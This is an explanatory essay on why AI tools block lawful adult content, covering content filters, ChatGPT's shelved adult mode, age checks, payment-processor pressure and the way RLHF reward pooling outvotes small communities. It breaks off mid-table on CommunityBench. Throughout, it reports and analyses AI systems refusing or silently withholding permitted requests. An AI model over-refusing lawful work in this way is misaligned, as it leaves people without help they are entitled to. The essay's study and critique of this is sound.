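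Riccio, Curto and Oliver encountered six kinds of intervention by image generators. Some generators rejected the prompt or withheld the finished images, which users can at least recognise as a block. Microsoft's service, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3, could also return a black screen, blur the pictures, ask for a more specific prompt or produce fewer than the usual four images. A user who receives two pictures of a beach might not realise that a filter removed the others.

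Gao, Chen and colleagues, in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, found that the policies of 14 consumer tools described moderation practices comprehensively. But the secretary cannot learn from a general description whether the word "nude", a bare chest or somebody's face caused her block. She could reword the request and try again, but OpenAI may treat that as circumventing its safeguards, and the Alicante researchers found Midjourney hard to test because repeated flagged prompts could get them banned.

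That leaves informal complaints, such as the comment Don Ramsey left for AANR. These illustrate the frustration but can't show how many lawful requests the filters block.

A modest appeal process would tell the user which category caused the block and let her ask a person to review the request and any withheld picture. Reviewing every blocked picture would be expensive, and the developer could not safely show users some of what its filters catch. But it could start with disputed requests that scored just above the threshold for adult nudity and showed no sign of involving a child or a real person. Those reviews would also help the developer find its mistakes. If the secretary gives up after one black screen, the developer's records show a block and no complaint, as they would if the filter had been right.

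## Age checks, payment companies and law

Developers deliberately forbid a good deal of lawful material, in addition to the lawful requests their filters block by mistake. Written erotica about adults is generally legal in the United States, the United Kingdom and most of the European Union, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict it. A company that allows it has to keep children away from it and keep the support of investors, banks and app stores that may not want to be associated with it. OpenAI ran into several of these problems when it tried to relax its rule for adults.

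### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow more adult content from December, including "erotica for verified adults", as The Independent reported. He presented the change as part of a principle of treating adult users like adults. When people objected, he answered that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). His staff had no warning of the announcement. OpenAI had introduced an advisory council on wellbeing only hours earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

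OpenAI did not launch the feature in December and moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, saying that "getting the experience right will take more time" (quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*). Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

The planned feature would have covered only text, with no explicit pictures, audio or video, and a spokesperson described the output as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. It would have helped a writer of kink fiction a lot, but it probably wouldn't have helped the lake club, which wants a picture.

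The first objections to erotic chats in ChatGPT came from OpenAI's eight-member advisory council. When OpenAI briefed the members in January, they all agreed that the chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access them. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder reports that OpenAI had already told the council it would go ahead with the chats.

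OpenAI staff worried about compulsive use, users drifting towards more extreme material, and chats replacing real relationships. One senior employee left over the plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

OpenAI's engineers had a harder time than they expected. They couldn't reliably undo earlier training that had taught the models to avoid sexual content. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI also struggled to allow erotica while blocking non-consensual scenes, a distinction kink writers depend on.

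Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", particularly after xAI's Grok had produced fake nudes of real people. The Next Web suggests this objection may have been decisive, which is plausible but a guess. OpenAI said there was too little empirical evidence about the effects of erotic chats and attachment to AI. It planned to do long-term research before deciding, and wanted to concentrate on tools such as coding assistants.

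OpenAI's plan for an adult-content option in ChatGPT still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and OpenAI had announced none by early December. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting available to adults, but it only makes the model more cautious, which may suit a religious user but not a kink writer.

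### How a company guesses a user's age

Age assurance is any method of estimating or verifying whether a user is an adult. ChatGPT uses one method for almost everybody and another for people who dispute the first method's result.

The first is age prediction, in which a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active, the general topics of conversation and the age the user gave. The estimate can outweigh a stated date of birth, and it can change, so an adult may lose the adult version after years of using it. When OpenAI is not confident in the estimate, it applies the safer settings (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026).

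According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, those settings have been part of ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. The chatbot there avoids romantic language, doesn't imply that it has feelings, and handles sexual roleplay, gore and some other subjects more cautiously.

An adult the system mistakes for a teenager can ask for the second method, a check by an outside company, Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. The ID must show the person's full name, date of birth and face, but the user may cover the document number. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age.

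Age prediction can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week would have had access to adult chats. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. The other reports mention an error rate of about 10% without making clear whose ages the system got wrong.

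As with a filter's threshold, moving the cut-off to reduce one error increases the other. Suppose a service has 900 million adult users and takes 5% of them for minors. That is 45 million adults, far more than the 12 million teenagers it takes for adults, even though the error rate for adults is less than half the rate for teenagers. Halving the number of teenagers missed could easily double the number of adults affected.

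Complaints are also a poor guide to how strict the cut-off should be. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version gets an email and can complain, but a fifteen-year-old placed in the adult version has no reason to report the mistake. A company that relied on complaints would therefore relax the cut-off too far.

Losing the adult version affects some adults more than others. The lake club's secretary might get a visitor guide without the advice on erections. A sex educator who prepares lessons for teenagers in the evenings may resemble a teenager when a system uses topics and hours to estimate age, although OpenAI has not published error rates by profession or community.

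### Why an identity check weighs more on some people

Taking a selfie for an identity check is a minor nuisance for most adults, but the harm if the record leaks varies enormously. The expected cost of the check is roughly that harm multiplied by the chance of a leak. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected cost is one cent for someone who would pay $100 to avoid the embarrassment, and $5 for a schoolteacher who would lose a $50,000 job if parents learned of her kink writing. Money is the wrong measure of the harm to a gay man in a country that imprisons gay people.

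In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers who had breached a contractor might have obtained the ID photographs of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them in to prove their age. OpenAI's arrangement with Persona reduces the risk of a similar leak, because Persona deletes the documents quickly and OpenAI never receives them. But smaller companies may have less reason to be careful. NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) notes that the chatbot company Character.AI's terms allow it to share data with vendors and advertising partners, and warns that wider age checks could create a valuable new source of data for targeting advertisements.

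How much an age check reveals about users also depends on who has to take it. A record of verification shows nothing about a person's interests if every user must verify, but it is close to a list of people who want erotica if only they must. ChatGPT's present system falls between these cases, because an adult might verify simply to stop being treated as a teenager. An adult mode limited to verified users would have made verification a stronger sign that someone wanted erotica.

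The check can also fail for reasons unrelated to age. When Persona compares a selfie with an ID, a transgender person may not match a photograph taken before transition. A woman who wears a face veil would presumably have to remove it. People who cannot pass the check, or are afraid to try, keep the teenage version, and the company will probably count them as cautious users or not notice them.

### Rules that arrive through payment companies

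A site that meets the age-check requirements may still lose the ability to take payments. A card payment passes from the site to a processor such as Stripe, then to the site's bank (the acquirer), and then through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the customer's bank. Mastercard sets rules for acquirers, which pass them to processors, which pass them to sites.

One of these, Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, prohibits transactions that are illegal or that Mastercard, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", thinks may damage its goodwill. The examples include images of non-consensual sex and of bestiality that are patently offensive and lack serious artistic value, and any other material that Mastercard considers unacceptable. Acquiring banks that fail to act on complaints face heavy penalties. Because these banks cannot predict Mastercard's judgement but may have to pay for getting it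 wrong, they have good reason to be stricter than the rule, and so does each company below them in the payment chain.

FetLife, a social network for kink communities, lost both of its merchant accounts in 2017 when a card company had them closed. The card company complained to one bank of "blood, needles, and vampirism" and gave the other only "illegal or immoral reasons". FetLife deleted hundreds of groups and thousands of listed fetishes, according to VICE's *Kinky social network FetLife deletes thousands of fetishes to stay online*. It also restricted subjects such as scarification and consensual scenes that imitate force. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for free expression online, found no evidence of illegal content and doubted that FetLife had broken the card networks' rules. FetLife had made its changes but still couldn't take cards when EFF published *Payment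 processors are still policing your sex life* (2017).

OnlyFans, which was paying creators more than $300 million a month, had more leverage. In August 2021 the subscription site, which many sex workers use, announced a ban on sexually explicit content from October. Its chief executive blamed three banks, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of New York Mellon and Metro Bank, and their concern about "reputational risk". The site dropped the ban within a week after it "secured assurances" from banks, according to Fortune's *OnlyFans tries to win back its spurned lovers* (2021). The ban would still have allowed non-sexual nudity, according to The Journal's *OnlyFans founder blames unfair banks for ban on explicit sexual content* (2021). Sex workers would therefore have lost their income from explicit content, even though naturists could have kept their pictures on the site.

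In July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout asked payment companies to stop serving game stores that sold games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Within days Steam, the largest PC game store, banned "certain kinds of adult content". Mastercard denied requiring any restrictions and said it allows all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that it had told payment processors it distributes legal games, but that they had rejected this and cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, according to PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*. Both accounts may be accurate, because the processors could have acted out of fear of breaking Mastercard's rule even if Mastercard never reviewed any games.

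The smaller store itch.io went further, responding to a complaint about particular violent games by hiding every page marked as adult, including a great many unrelated to the complaint. It explained in *Update on NSFW content* (2025) that anyone can publish there, that it couldn't rely on the tags on its more than two million pages, and that a small company has "limited ability to 'push back'". About a week later it began to list free adult pages again, while talks with the payment processors over paid ones continued.

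### The same pressure on AI services

Civitai, a site where people share image models and generate pictures, faced similar demands in 2025. Under pressure from payment processors, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and fetishes involving bodily excretions, including diapers. Content that used the likeness of real people could no longer earn money and became harder to find, but it stayed on the site, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. A policy based on consent would instead have allowed pictures of invented adults in diapers and banned pictures of real women who had never agreed to appear.

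Civitai's card payments stopped that May despite the changes. The site then banned models made to imitate real people, citing payment processors and new laws. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that in July a similar site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and depictions of celebrities, also because of payment processors.

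Some of this pressure did good. People had used models on Civitai to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and payment companies acted after the site had been slow to respond. Payment companies also face legal risk. In July 2026 a federal judge ruled that Visa must answer claims that it profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub, according to McGrady (2026), in *Court*. The ruling lets the case proceed without establishing that the claims are true, but it makes card networks' lawyers unlikely to recommend more tolerance.

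App stores impose rules on developers more directly. Apple, which removed Tumblr's app in 2018, prohibits overtly sexual or pornographic material in apps. Google Play also bans pornography but allows nudity for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes if it is not gratuitous. A developer that wants its assistant on phones has to consider both sets of rules, although neither app stores nor payment companies were among the reported reasons for shelving ChatGPT's adult mode. A naturist federation that built its own image generator would be in a weaker position, closer to itch.io's than to OnlyFans's, and would need a payment processor willing to distinguish its pictures from pornography.

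### What the law requires

The law requires less than these companies do, and most of its requirements are meant to protect children. Separate laws on sexual images of minors and on intimate images made without consent apply regardless of the user's age.

US state laws differ widely. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, and many other states have similar laws. A site devoted to AI erotica would exceed that threshold, but a general assistant is unlikely to. Non-sexual nudity should not count, because the definition requires an appeal to sexual interest. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a person's social needs. A company that knows a user is a minor must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot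 from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The law does not forbid erotica for adults. Another California law is due to require operating systems and app stores to tell apps the user's age range from 2027, which could spare people from proving their age to each service.

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act requires services that publish or host pornography to use "highly effective" age assurance, and a tick-box confirming that the user is over 18 does not qualify. The media regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom has said that the Act covers AI tools that generate pornography. But the Act defines pornography as content produced mainly for sexual arousal, and its age-check duties exclude text-only content. The club's beach scene should therefore fall outside those duties,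 and OpenAI's text-only adult mode apparently would have too. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots, but those duties would not cover lawful erotica.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 recommend age verification for pornography. These duties were written for services that spread users' content to the public, so they fit private chatbot conversations poorly. The EU's AI Act does not ban erotica or require assistants in general to check ages. Data protection law, meanwhile, limits age checks, and NYU Stern quotes the European Data Protection Board's advice that age assurance must be "the least intrusive possible". Individual countries can be stricter. OpenAI requires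 ChatGPT users in Italy to verify their age and deactivates accounts that miss the deadline, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*.

| What a company does | Why |
|---|---|
| OpenAI checks the age of users in Italy | Legal requirement, according to OpenAI |
| A pornographic image generator checks ages in the UK | Legal requirement |
| A companion chatbot withholds explicit images from known minors in California | Legal requirement |
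| OpenAI predicts ages in countries that do not require it | Mostly precaution, though it may also help in lawsuits |
| OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to write erotica for adults | Company policy |
| itch.io hides lawful adult games | Payment companies' demands |
| A developer declines to draw any non-sexual nudity | Company policy, partly to protect real people |

Precaution is sometimes reasonable. In March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and a court can find a company negligent even if the company has broken no rule about chatbots. Lawyers have to plan for the most sympathetic plaintiff, who is likely to be a child.

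### The child-safety case for strict defaults

Advocates for children can accept almost everything naturists and kink communities say about their own practices and still want a strict default. They worry about a thirteen-year-old who is drawn into months of sexual roleplay, cannot get that time back, and had no say in whether adults' convenience was worth the risk. Adults who cannot get erotica from ChatGPT can find it elsewhere within minutes.

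A chatbot may also be more harmful than a pornographic website. It answers each message personally, can remember what a child likes and is available all night, and nobody else is there to notice when something goes wrong. The family of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. His case wasn't about sex, but it made the advisers' warning about attachment hard to dismiss. Companies also earn more when people keep talking, and Altman reportedly suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

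Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens in autumn 2026 and called it an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that protections OpenAI had promised were not working as described. If the version built for teenagers fails to protect them, and the system that assigns teenagers to it misses a large share of them, then the general ban on erotica is protecting millions of children whom nothing else protects. Those who want to lift the ban should first show that the other safeguards work.

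This is a strong argument for keeping erotic roleplay away from anyone whose age is uncertain, and OpenAI in effect accepted it. The argument is weaker for information about nonsexual nudity and sex education. A teenager who reads the lake club's guide learns to bring a towel and ask before taking photographs. Teenagers also need frank answers about sex, contraception and sexual orientation, perhaps most of all when they can't ask at home. Restricting this information like erotica protects them from very little. Images are harder, because a tool that draws nude adults might also draw nude children, and checking the user's age doesn't prevent that.

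## Why pooled preferences outvote small groups

Even without pressure from banks, regulators or child-safety groups, a developer could end up with a model that refuses the lake club's requests, because preference training pools the judgements of its raters, few of whom are likely to be naturists.

### How a reward model learns from choices

Engineers call the model that learns to score answers a reward model, and each score a reward. In the simplest case raters choose between two responses, and training adjusts the rewards until they predict those choices well. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

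P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards. Only the difference between them, the margin, affects the prediction. A margin of 0 predicts an even split, a margin of 1 predicts that 73% of choices will favour A, and a margin of 2 predicts 88%. If raters choose A with probability p, the best-fitting margin is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that when the raters come from several groups, a single reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most common form of preference training.)

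Suppose raters compare two responses to a request for a naturist visitor guide, a polite refusal and the guide itself. A majority group supplies 95% of the ratings and prefers the refusal 80% of the time. A naturist community supplies the other 5% and prefers the guide 90% of the time, so it prefers the refusal 10% of the time. The pooled preference for refusing is:

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.765

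| Whose ratings the model learns from | Prefer the refusal | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 80% | 1.39 for refusing |
| Everyone | 76.5% | 1.18 for refusing |
| Community only | 10% | 2.20 for answering |

Including the community's ratings reduces the margin by only 0.21. The community would have to supply about 43% of the ratings for the two responses to score equally. The secretary can describe her club in the request, but this helps little if the same pool of raters judged requests like hers.

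The margin also reflects how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much they care. A rater who is slightly uneasy about nudity and always picks the refusal counts as much as a naturist who needs the guide and always picks it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that when people's choices are completely consistent, their comparisons no longer show how strong their preferences are.

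To measure the effect of group size, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different tastes. They trained one reward model on each mix of the two groups and checked how often it predicted each group's choices.

| Majority raters per minority rater | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 | 72% | 45% |
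| 10 | 72% | 42% |

When the minority was outnumbered two to one, the reward model was already no better at predicting its choices than guessing, which would be right half the time. The naturists in the invented example are outnumbered nineteen to one.

### From a majority to near certainty

The next stage trains the assistant to produce responses with high rewards, subject to a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. A setting called β controls the size of the penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what happens when raters disagree about two responses. If training fully achieves its objective, the chance of each response is proportional to:

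(its chance in the starting model) × (the share of raters who prefer it)^(1/β)

Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to at least the tenth power. Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model was equally likely to refuse or answer. The pooled preference of 76.5% then produces a model that writes the guide about once in 134,000 requests. Without the naturist raters, the model would write it about once in a million requests. With them included, even a starting model that wrote the guide 99% of the time would end up writing it about once in 1,350 requests.

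The 80% is an invented figure, and real training may stop well short of this result. If most raters preferred the guide, the same process would make the model write it almost every time. A religious community that wanted more caution than the majority would then be outvoted instead.

Under the same formula, preference training cannot restore what the starting model lacks. A response that starts with zero probability still has zero after multiplication, however much the raters like it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this bias "preference collapse" and found it in experiments with two small models. If a filter removed a community's pages from the pretraining data, the community may therefore gain little from having its members rate answers later.

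The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point and also keeps its responses varied. Slocum and colleagues propose controlling these two effects separately. With the right setting and an evenly balanced starting model, a model trained with their method would refuse 76.5% of the requests in the example, matching the raters. In practice, they got the best results between this setting and ordinary training, because quality fell as variety increased. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, but researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error.

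Measuring preferences more accurately would not remove the conflict between large and small groups. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) considers two groups, making up 99% and 1% of the population, whose preferences are completely different. A system that maximises total welfare follows only the larger group's preferences, even with perfect information about both.

### Choosing the raters and combining their ratings

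Developers decide whom to recruit as raters, what scale to use and how to handle disagreement. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested all three choices. It recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to prompts about gender. They scored each response from one to five on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The responses came from an older model without safety filters, so some were offensive. People who rated the same response disagreed in about 85% of cases.

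Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they presumably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating.

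Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by about 5 points, and using White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6. These differences were small but consistent across the models. Conservative and Black participants had been more satisfied with the original responses, so training on their ratings presumably changed the models less.

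The way the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each response | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Using only unanimous ratings may have worked poorly because unanimity was rare, which left little data. But averaging leaves one rating per response, as majority voting does, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. That supports the researchers' view that disagreement contains useful information. With every rating kept, the five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for an agree-or-disagree scale.

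Majority voting would make the naturists' position worse. If three random raters from the invented pool vote on each comparison, the refusal wins 86% of comparisons, although only 76.5% of individual ratings favour it. The learned margin rises from 1.18 to 1.82 before the assistant is trained.

The study is a limited guide to serving small communities. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by the same standard of toxicity, so the results do not show which model each group would have liked best. Only 18 participants gave their pronouns as "they/them", too few for a separate analysis. The prompts concerned gender, not nudity, and the listed participant characteristics did not include membership of a community such as a naturist club.

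### Three targets for pluralistic alignment

A developer that wants to stop outvoting small groups needs to aim for pluralistic alignment, which means training or steering models to serve people whose values differ instead of one averaged set of preferences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three targets that researchers still use. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveyed 70 works available by October 14, 2026, and argued that any claim to have met a target must also specify whose judgements define success.

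Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If a town councillor asks whether to permit a nude beach, an Overton-pluralistic answer would include the naturists' case along with the objections. This approach is a poor fit for the secretary's guide, because she asked for towel rules, and a survey of opinions about nudity would be the moral commentary she wants to avoid. It may also leave out a small group's views, because Sorensen and colleagues count a view without conclusive evidence as reasonable only if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths" of the population agree. Judging by British Naturism's poll, naturism might have enough support in the UK to qualify, but a small kink community might not.

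Wu and Bodhwani evaluate such answers with two fractions:

coverage = supported views included ÷ all supported views

validity = supported views included ÷ all views included

If people hold four views about the beach, and the model presents three of them plus one that nobody holds, coverage and validity are both 3/4. A model that lists every view it can generate may have high coverage but low validity. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for training even a single small model to give several perspectives.

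Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a particular group's view when asked. This fits the secretary's request best, since the assistant would write the guide from the club's point of view. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the same aim to organisations' own policies and requires the model to adopt the policy itself instead of imitating typical results. In one area it studied, models were about equally accurate in their final answers even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the intended reasoning. An assistant might likewise repeat the club's towel rule correctly but fall back on hotel norms when a visitor asks about something the rules don't cover.

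Steering also has risks. Someone has to decide which views a model may adopt, and Sorensen and colleagues give hate speech as an example of a view to exclude. They also warn that a broad label can reduce a group to a stereotype. A model told only to write "as a naturist" would probably miss the difference between AANR's etiquette and the more openly affectionate habits of SCNA.

Wu and Bodhwani measure steering by comparing the model's distance from the group's real answers before and after the instruction. A change in behaviour alone would prove little, because the model could be moving towards a caricature of the group. In the invented example, community members prefer the guide 90% of the time. If a model writes it 23.5% of the time by default and 70% of the time when told about the club, the distance falls from 66.5 percentage points to 20.

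Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would give it. This is useful for simulating a survey. In tests of older models, Sorensen and colleagues found that preference training made answers less like those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany. But a small group gains very little from an assistant that answers its users this way. A model that matched the invented pool would write the secretary's guide 23.5% of the time, with 19 percentage points coming from the majority's occasional preference for answering and only 4.5 from the naturists. Without any naturist raters, the model would still write the guide 20% of the time.

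A common measure of this target, total variation distance, adds up the differences between the model's share for each answer and the population's, then halves the result. It can hide the loss of a rare view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group whose members choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, while the model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives the third answer. They therefore recommend checking separately whether the model still gives rare answers.

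Errors about different groups can also cancel out. Suppose two groups of equal size choose an answer 80% and 20% of the time, and a model reverses the two figures. Its average still matches the whole population's, at 50%, even though it is wrong about both groups.

Matching the answers of the club's own members would serve the secretary much better, but someone would first have to collect those answers. A survey of 1,000 people might include 50 naturists, and if 90% of them preferred the guide, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. It would be much larger for naturists over 60 or for a single club.

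Of the 70 works in the survey, 29 specified both a target and a real group of people to compare the model with. Wu and Bodhwani counted 38 uses of the three targets in these works: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. None of the Overton work examined the range of views within a country or a smaller group, so researchers have little evidence on whether a model can describe disagreements among naturists.

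### Raising the reward of the worst-off group

Developers can also change how they combine the groups' rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a max-min objective, which judges a model by how well it serves the group it serves worst:

choose the model π that maximises [ min over groups u of R_u(π) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_start)

R_u(π) is the average reward that group u's reward model gives π's responses. The last term penalizes π for moving away from the starting model. A group with 5% of the raters counts as much as one with 95%.

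The method first sorts raters into groups by assigning each one to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining each model on its assigned raters, and repeating until the groups stop changing. It then trains the assistant in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the assistant to raise that group's reward. In testing, the sorting placed every simulated rater correctly, but the two groups were equal in size. Finding a community that makes up one rater in twenty would be harder, and impossible if the developer had recruited none of its members.

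Max-min training can help a lot when one response can satisfy everybody. In one experiment, 80% of the simulated raters favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. In a test with a larger model, GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the original model's. Judged by the minority's preferences, the max-min responses were better 60% of the time, against 45% for ordinary training with ten majority raters per minority rater. The majority also did slightly better with max-min training, at 57.5% against 55.1%.

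The lake club could benefit in the same way if the majority actually objects to a suggestive tone, since a plain, practical guide might then satisfy both groups. But if the majority objects to the assistant writing any naturist guide, no single response can satisfy both. Whether people who will never use the guide should have any say is a separate question. Brodkey and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which two equally large groups each get a value of 1 from their preferred response and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats everyone alike gives an average of 1/2, however it mixes the responses. Giving each group its preferred response raises the average to 1.

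Max-min training can only change how disappointment is divided between the groups, and that division depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point for each group's reward scale. The Bradley-Terry formula determines the margin between two responses but not the zero point, so the ratings alone cannot show which group is worse off. In the earlier invented example, without the penalty, the same rater choices can lead to two different refusal rates. If each group's less preferred response counts as zero, max-min training makes the model refuse 61% of the time. If each group's favourite counts as zero, so that the rewards measure losses, the model refuses 39% of the time.

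*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the max-min value as a minimum that every group must receive, then looks for the best overall result that meets it. This allows any further benefits that can be gained without harming the worst-off group, but it does not make opposed preferences compatible. Groups may also misreport their preferences to influence a shared model, a problem that *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) discusses.

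A developer can avoid the conflict by letting the model respond differently to different groups. Brodkey and colleagues tested this with people's ratings of four coffees. For each group, they divided the satisfaction it would have got from its best fixed choice by the satisfaction it got from the trained policy, so a lower ratio is better. The worst-served group's ratio averaged 1.28 when everyone shared one policy and 1.08 when the policy could use group membership.

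## Methods for fitting a model to one community

In the coffee experiment, researchers had already collected ratings from each group, but the lake club has perhaps a page of rules, some old newsletters and very little money. The table lists the main ways a group could use such material to adapt an assistant, roughly from cheapest to most expensive for the group.

| Method | What the group supplies | What researchers tested it on |
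|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | A page of text | Reddit communities of many sizes |
| Model trained to follow a stated policy | A page of text, if a developer offers such a model | Invented organisations, such as a games company |
| Classifier that reads a policy | A page of text and a computer with a good graphics card | OpenAI's own content policies |
| Small community models that advise a large one | A large collection of the community's writing | Political leanings and continents |
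| Fine-tuning a downloadable model | A large collection of writing and technical skill | Eating-disorder support groups and Russian-language conflict forums |

None of these tests gives a separate result for naturists or any sexual community. All of them used text, so they are relevant to the club's visitor guide and photography policy but not to its illustration.

### Rules in the prompt

The secretary can paste the club's rules above her request and tell the assistant to follow them. If the club runs an assistant on its own website, it can put the rules in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Either method costs almost nothing, and the club can change a rule by editing a sentence.

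Written rules are an incomplete guide to a community's norms. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) examined moderation in Reddit communities and found that stated rules rarely capture all the criteria moderators apply. Much of the rest comes from familiarity with how the community works. For example, a naturist club may have a rule against "inappropriate behaviour" and rely on everybody knowing that this includes staring.

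Past moderation decisions can fill some of the gaps in a community's written rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested a system called Jev, which reads text but returns a choice and a probability instead of a written answer. Given a subreddit's rules, Jev had to choose which one a comment broke, if any. It generally chose the right rule more often when also given the five most similar earlier comments from the same subreddit, with the decision on each. A second system, Laya, often flagged more or fewer comments when given past decisions, without getting better at distinguishing comments that broke the rules from those that didn't.

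The club could therefore add a few past rulings on photographs to its prompt, including some in which the committee allowed the photograph. It has far fewer rulings to choose from than a large subreddit, so it will less often have one that closely matches a new case.

### What CommunityBench measured

The broadest test of whether models can work from a description of a community is *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026), which covers 6,919 subreddits and 12,149 test items. GPT-4o wrote a profile of each subreddit from its 50 most upvoted posts. Lin and Wei then gave 17 models a profile, a post and about four comments on it, and set them four tasks:

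- pick the comment the community liked best;
- predict how the community's votes divided among the comments;
- work out which community a pattern of votes came from;
- write a reply in the community's style.

| Model | Picked the favourite comment | Got the favourite right when predicting votes | Identified the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 33% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 32% | 84% |
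| Grok-4 | 37% | 35% | 82% |
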